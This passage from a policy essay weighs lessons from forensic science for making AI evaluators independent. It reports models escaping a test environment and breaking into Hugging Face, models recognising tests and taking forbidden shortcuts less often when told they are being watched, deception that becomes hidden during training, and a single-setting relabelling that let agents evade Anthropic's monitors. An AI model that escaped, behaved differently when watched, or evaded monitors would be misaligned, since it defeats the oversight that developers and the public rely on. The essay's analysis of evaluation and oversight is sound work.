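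The drawback is that academic researchers and affected people, who have the strongest reasons to challenge a reassuring finding, would normally see only the public statement. They would know the conclusion and its stated limits but could not check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. A regulator might also not see the full report when it most needed to, because a report that wrongly cleared a model would identify nothing to correct. Giving regulators every full report would fix this second problem.

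In criminal courts, a protective order lets a defence expert study secret code and testify about its faults without releasing the code. A regulator could similarly appoint a few outside critics, give them the evaluator's full report under a duty of confidentiality, and publish their objections next to the evaluator's conclusions. Under this arrangement, which no law described here provides for, the evaluator would also have to answer the critics' questions, much as a forensic analyst has to answer a defence lawyer's.

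Developers have good reasons to worry about showing evidence to more people. A report may describe a way to bypass a model's safeguards, which criminals could use the same day, or a training method that a rival could copy. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report because of the second concern. The stakes are usually higher than with DNA software, because a leaked method for making a weapon cannot be taken back and no court award would make up for the harm.

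The details of a flaw in a developer's safeguards could stay confidential until the developer fixes it, as is normal with software security flaws. Information that would help someone build a weapon may have to stay secret permanently, but a critic with a security clearance could still check it. Kalkar and colleagues would add security checks on evaluators, controlled rooms or computer systems that prevent copying, and the loss of a licence for anyone who mishandles secrets.

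Commercial secrets are a weaker reason to keep evidence from a critic who is bound by such rules. STRmix's developers let defence experts inspect its source code under a confidentiality agreement, and it is still one of the two leading programs. An AI company has more to lose from a leak, and even a careful expert may later work for a competitor. These risks could justify excluding particular people or limiting how many can see a document, but not letting the developer alone decide what counts as a secret. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how much protection such information needs.

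## Where does the comparison with forensic science break down?

The comparison with forensic science is weakest on access. Once evidence reaches a crime laboratory, the scientists can usually examine it without further help from the police. An AI evaluator has to study a system that the developer runs, keeps changing and may use internally long before release. This weakens the case for keeping evaluators at a distance from developers, but not for giving them separate managers and funding.

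### Who is judged and who decides

Police and prosecutors use a laboratory's findings against someone else, whereas an AI evaluator's findings are about the developer that gave it access. This strengthens the case for independence, because the developer has already paid to build the model and so has a stake in it from the start. A detective often starts with no stake in whether a particular suspect is guilty, and can look for another if the evidence clears the first.

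Inconclusive findings also have different consequences. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, so an inconclusive laboratory report usually helps the defendant. Most AI developers don't have to prove that a model is safe, so they can normally release it even if an evaluator can't tell whether it is dangerous. A lenient evaluator can therefore help a developer without falsifying results as Fred Zain did, by testing less thoroughly and reporting that the evidence was unclear. A regulator could make this less tempting by deciding beforehand what follows an inconclusive result, such as a delay or tighter safeguards.

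Separation alone is less useful for AI evaluation than for forensic science because AI evaluation has no court. A judge has to rule on a criminal case, but usually nobody except the developer has to act on an evaluator's report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in developers' decisions.

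According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, appears to have had no formal procedure for problems that Anthropic declined to fix. Anthropic did act quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government. The employee and the board are both part of the developer, so only the government could act like a court, and only if it had the power to stop a release.

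### Retesting a model

An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's cooperation because the developer controls the model, the computers that run it and the records of what it did. In forensic science, a laboratory was able to retest the DNA evidence against Josiah Sutton in 2003 without the cooperation of the analyst who had got it wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on site for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working for organizations other than OpenAI did not give the investigators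 access to the model.

In principle, a model is easier to retest than a bloodstain, because testing uses up blood, whereas a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let others test it as often as they like. Outsiders need the developer's permission to retest a model unless it is published for anyone to download, and even then they can't see how the developer uses it internally. A law could require developers to keep each version that an evaluator has tested, with its records, for a second evaluator. Making evaluators independent of developers would not by itself give them access to models and records, so they also need a legal or contractual right to it.

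### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can recognise a test and may act differently as a result, which a bloodstain in a laboratory cannot do. Houston's forensic examiners sometimes recognised blind tests too, but those tests assessed the examiners, not the evidence.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. The study did not measure whether models would behave differently in a test.

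The evidence on behaviour is less clear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

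A small experiment suggests the opposite danger, that a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The figure fell to 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the behaviour of the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the extra line hinted at what the test was for.

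Anthropic's own figures do not show how large the problem is. Its researchers look inside its models for signs that the models think they are being tested. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the researchers linked such signs to a specific choice the model made, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

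This weakens the case for keeping evaluators at a distance from developers. An outsider who invents scenarios and sends them through a public interface will probably produce tests that are easier for the model to recognise than those of someone who can study how people really use it. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because OpenAI had records of both. Apollo Research (2026) gives this as a reason why external evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internal workings. But if only the developer's staff can make the comparison, outsiders have to take their word for it, so the evaluators who get this access should not work for the developer.

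### Findings that expire

A correct DNA result stays correct however long the case takes. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model or the software around it and people find new uses for it. The paper recommends that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

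A related weakness is that accreditation covers the laboratory rather than each sample, so it is less reliable when the things being tested change quickly. A sound method for testing blood can stay in use for years, but an evaluator accredited to test chatbots may not know how to test the teams of AI agents that appear a year later. An accrediting body could partly solve this by checking how well an evaluator develops and validates new methods, instead of approving a fixed list of methods.

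The speed of change in AI is a reason for evaluators to be constantly present rather than visit occasionally, though it has little bearing on who should employ them. A developer could release several models between two of Illinois's yearly audits. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents.

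### Why evaluators may need to work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main case against this practice. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. The result of the final test is also harder to trust if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo adds that a final test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development.

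Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it has an interest in it. But METR's assessment at Anthropic in March supports the argument. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Anthropic's Claude Code tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, so that it escaped monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing a finished model from outside could not have examined the monitors.

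Training can also hide problems from anyone who sees only the finished model. A tendency to deceive may grow during training and then become hidden because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to make it sound innocent. Developers can miss problems too. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

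Evaluators can do some of this work off site. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can cheaply let outsiders test unfinished versions of a model remotely. Monitoring systems and unwritten working habits are harder to examine that way. Even on site, evaluators may miss things, because employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

When a city separates its crime laboratory, it moves the scientists out of the police department, but separating AI evaluation means adding an independent team, because developers still need their own safety teams to find and fix problems during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them. This view suits developers, but Apollo Research also accepts that they know their own training runs better than outsiders feasibly could.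 Apollo argues for outside evaluators because they can specialise in detecting deception and apply what they learn at several companies.

### Is separate employment with close access enough?

Forensic scientists also have reasons to stay close to investigators. A laboratory that never speaks to detectives may test the wrong items, and the detectives may not follow up its results. But most examiners need a limited, predictable set of facts, so a case manager like Houston's can pass these on and withhold the rest.

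This filter would work less well for an AI evaluator looking for unknown problems, because whoever ran it would need to know in advance which information mattered. If the developer ran it, the developer could filter out evidence of a problem. Evaluators therefore need closer contact with developers than most forensic examiners need with detectives, and that contact exposes them to more contextual bias.

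Charnock and colleagues propose several safeguards for evaluators who work inside a developer. The table lists the main ones and some inferred drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate evaluators between reviews | They may grow too close to the developer's staff | New evaluators have to learn the systems |
| Make evaluators wait before joining the developer or a rival | They may soften findings to get a job, or take secrets with them | Recruiting evaluators becomes harder |
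| Disclose financial, professional and personal ties | Readers may not know about a conflict of interest | The conflict remains |
| Have colleagues outside the developer review the findings | Evaluators on a long stay may lose their independence | The reviewers know less about the company |
| Give evaluators editorial control and limit redactions | The developer may suppress bad news | The two sides may disagree about what is sensitive |
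| Let evaluators take concerns to the board or government | Managers may ignore a serious finding | It is hard to define "serious" in advance |

Review by outside colleagues could do more than Charnock et al. suggest. Evaluators embedded at the developer could collect transcripts and send them to colleagues elsewhere, who would grade them before hearing the developer's explanation. This would give some evaluators close access while keeping others away from irrelevant information. The developer would have to let the transcripts leave its premises, or at least provide a secure room where the graders never met its staff.

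*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, sets similar conditions. Under them, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because it is a major customer of Anthropic.

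Inspectors in other industries already have close access to companies that don't employ them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners work inside the largest American banks. But examiners had long worked inside banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not stop several from taking ruinous risks. Unlike most AI evaluators, these inspectors are also backed by a regulator that can order changes. American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present.

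Employing evaluators outside the developer while giving them close access largely answers the complaint that outsiders see too little. It also protects evaluators' jobs, although the developer can still end the arrangement. It does much less to reduce bias, which also affected the outside experts in Daniel Murrie's experiment.

### When the government is both user and evaluator

When a government uses AI on its own citizens and tests that AI itself, it resembles a police laboratory more closely than a private developer does. Suppose a benefits agency buys a system to detect fraud and has its own staff check it. The agency wants the system to work, uses its output to accuse people, and employs the staff who would have to report the system's errors. A person it accuses is in much the same position as a defendant. Michigan's unemployment system put people in that position when it wrongly accused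 them of fraud. An army that tests a model it is eager to use has a similar conflict of interest, and secrecy may prevent anyone else from checking the result.

The 2009 committee's recommendation fits these cases almost unchanged. The agency should still test a system before buying it, but the evaluator whose findings reassure the public should have managers and a budget outside that agency. That evaluator could be an audit office that answers to the legislature. The office would also need a right to see the supplier's records, to avoid the trouble Michigan's auditors had.

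Governments that promote AI have a less direct conflict of interest, but nuclear power offers a precedent for dealing with it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained for years that the promotion weakened the regulation. Congress abolished the commission, and the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975. A similar reform could move the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) out of the Department of Commerce, or Britain's AI Security Institute out of the department responsible for technology.

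Creating a separate agency for AI evaluation could backfire if the agency had no legal powers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, says that CAISI, METR and Apollo already lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests. A small agency outside a powerful department might have even less influence over developers. If it had a legal right to demand access, it could stay independent and still see the evidence, which is harder for a private evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation.

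### Would another precedent fit better?

Financial audit is a better guide than forensic science to the relationship between evaluator and developer. A company hires and pays an auditor to judge its accounts, and investors who can't check the accounts themselves rely on the result. American law makes senior audit staff wait a year before taking certain top finance jobs at a client, a rule that could readily be copied for AI evaluators. But auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules, and no comparable rules define a safe AI model.

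Credit ratings are a closer precedent than forensic science for the danger that developers will shop around for a lenient evaluator. Ratings are also forecasts, like many judgements about AI risk. But enough borrowers default for researchers to check whether a rating agency's forecasts are accurate. Nobody can check forecasts of rare AI catastrophes this way without waiting for the catastrophes that evaluations are meant to help prevent.

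Accident investigation is the best comparison after something has gone wrong, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence about a plane crash, and it publishes the probable cause without deciding who is legally liable. It draws on technical experts from manufacturers and airlines but writes the conclusions itself. The board was part of the Department of Transportation, whose regulators it sometimes had to criticise, until Congress made it fully independent in 1975. METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI without the board's legal powers. Accident investigation helps less with the decision to release a model, which the developer has to make before anyone knows what will go wrong.
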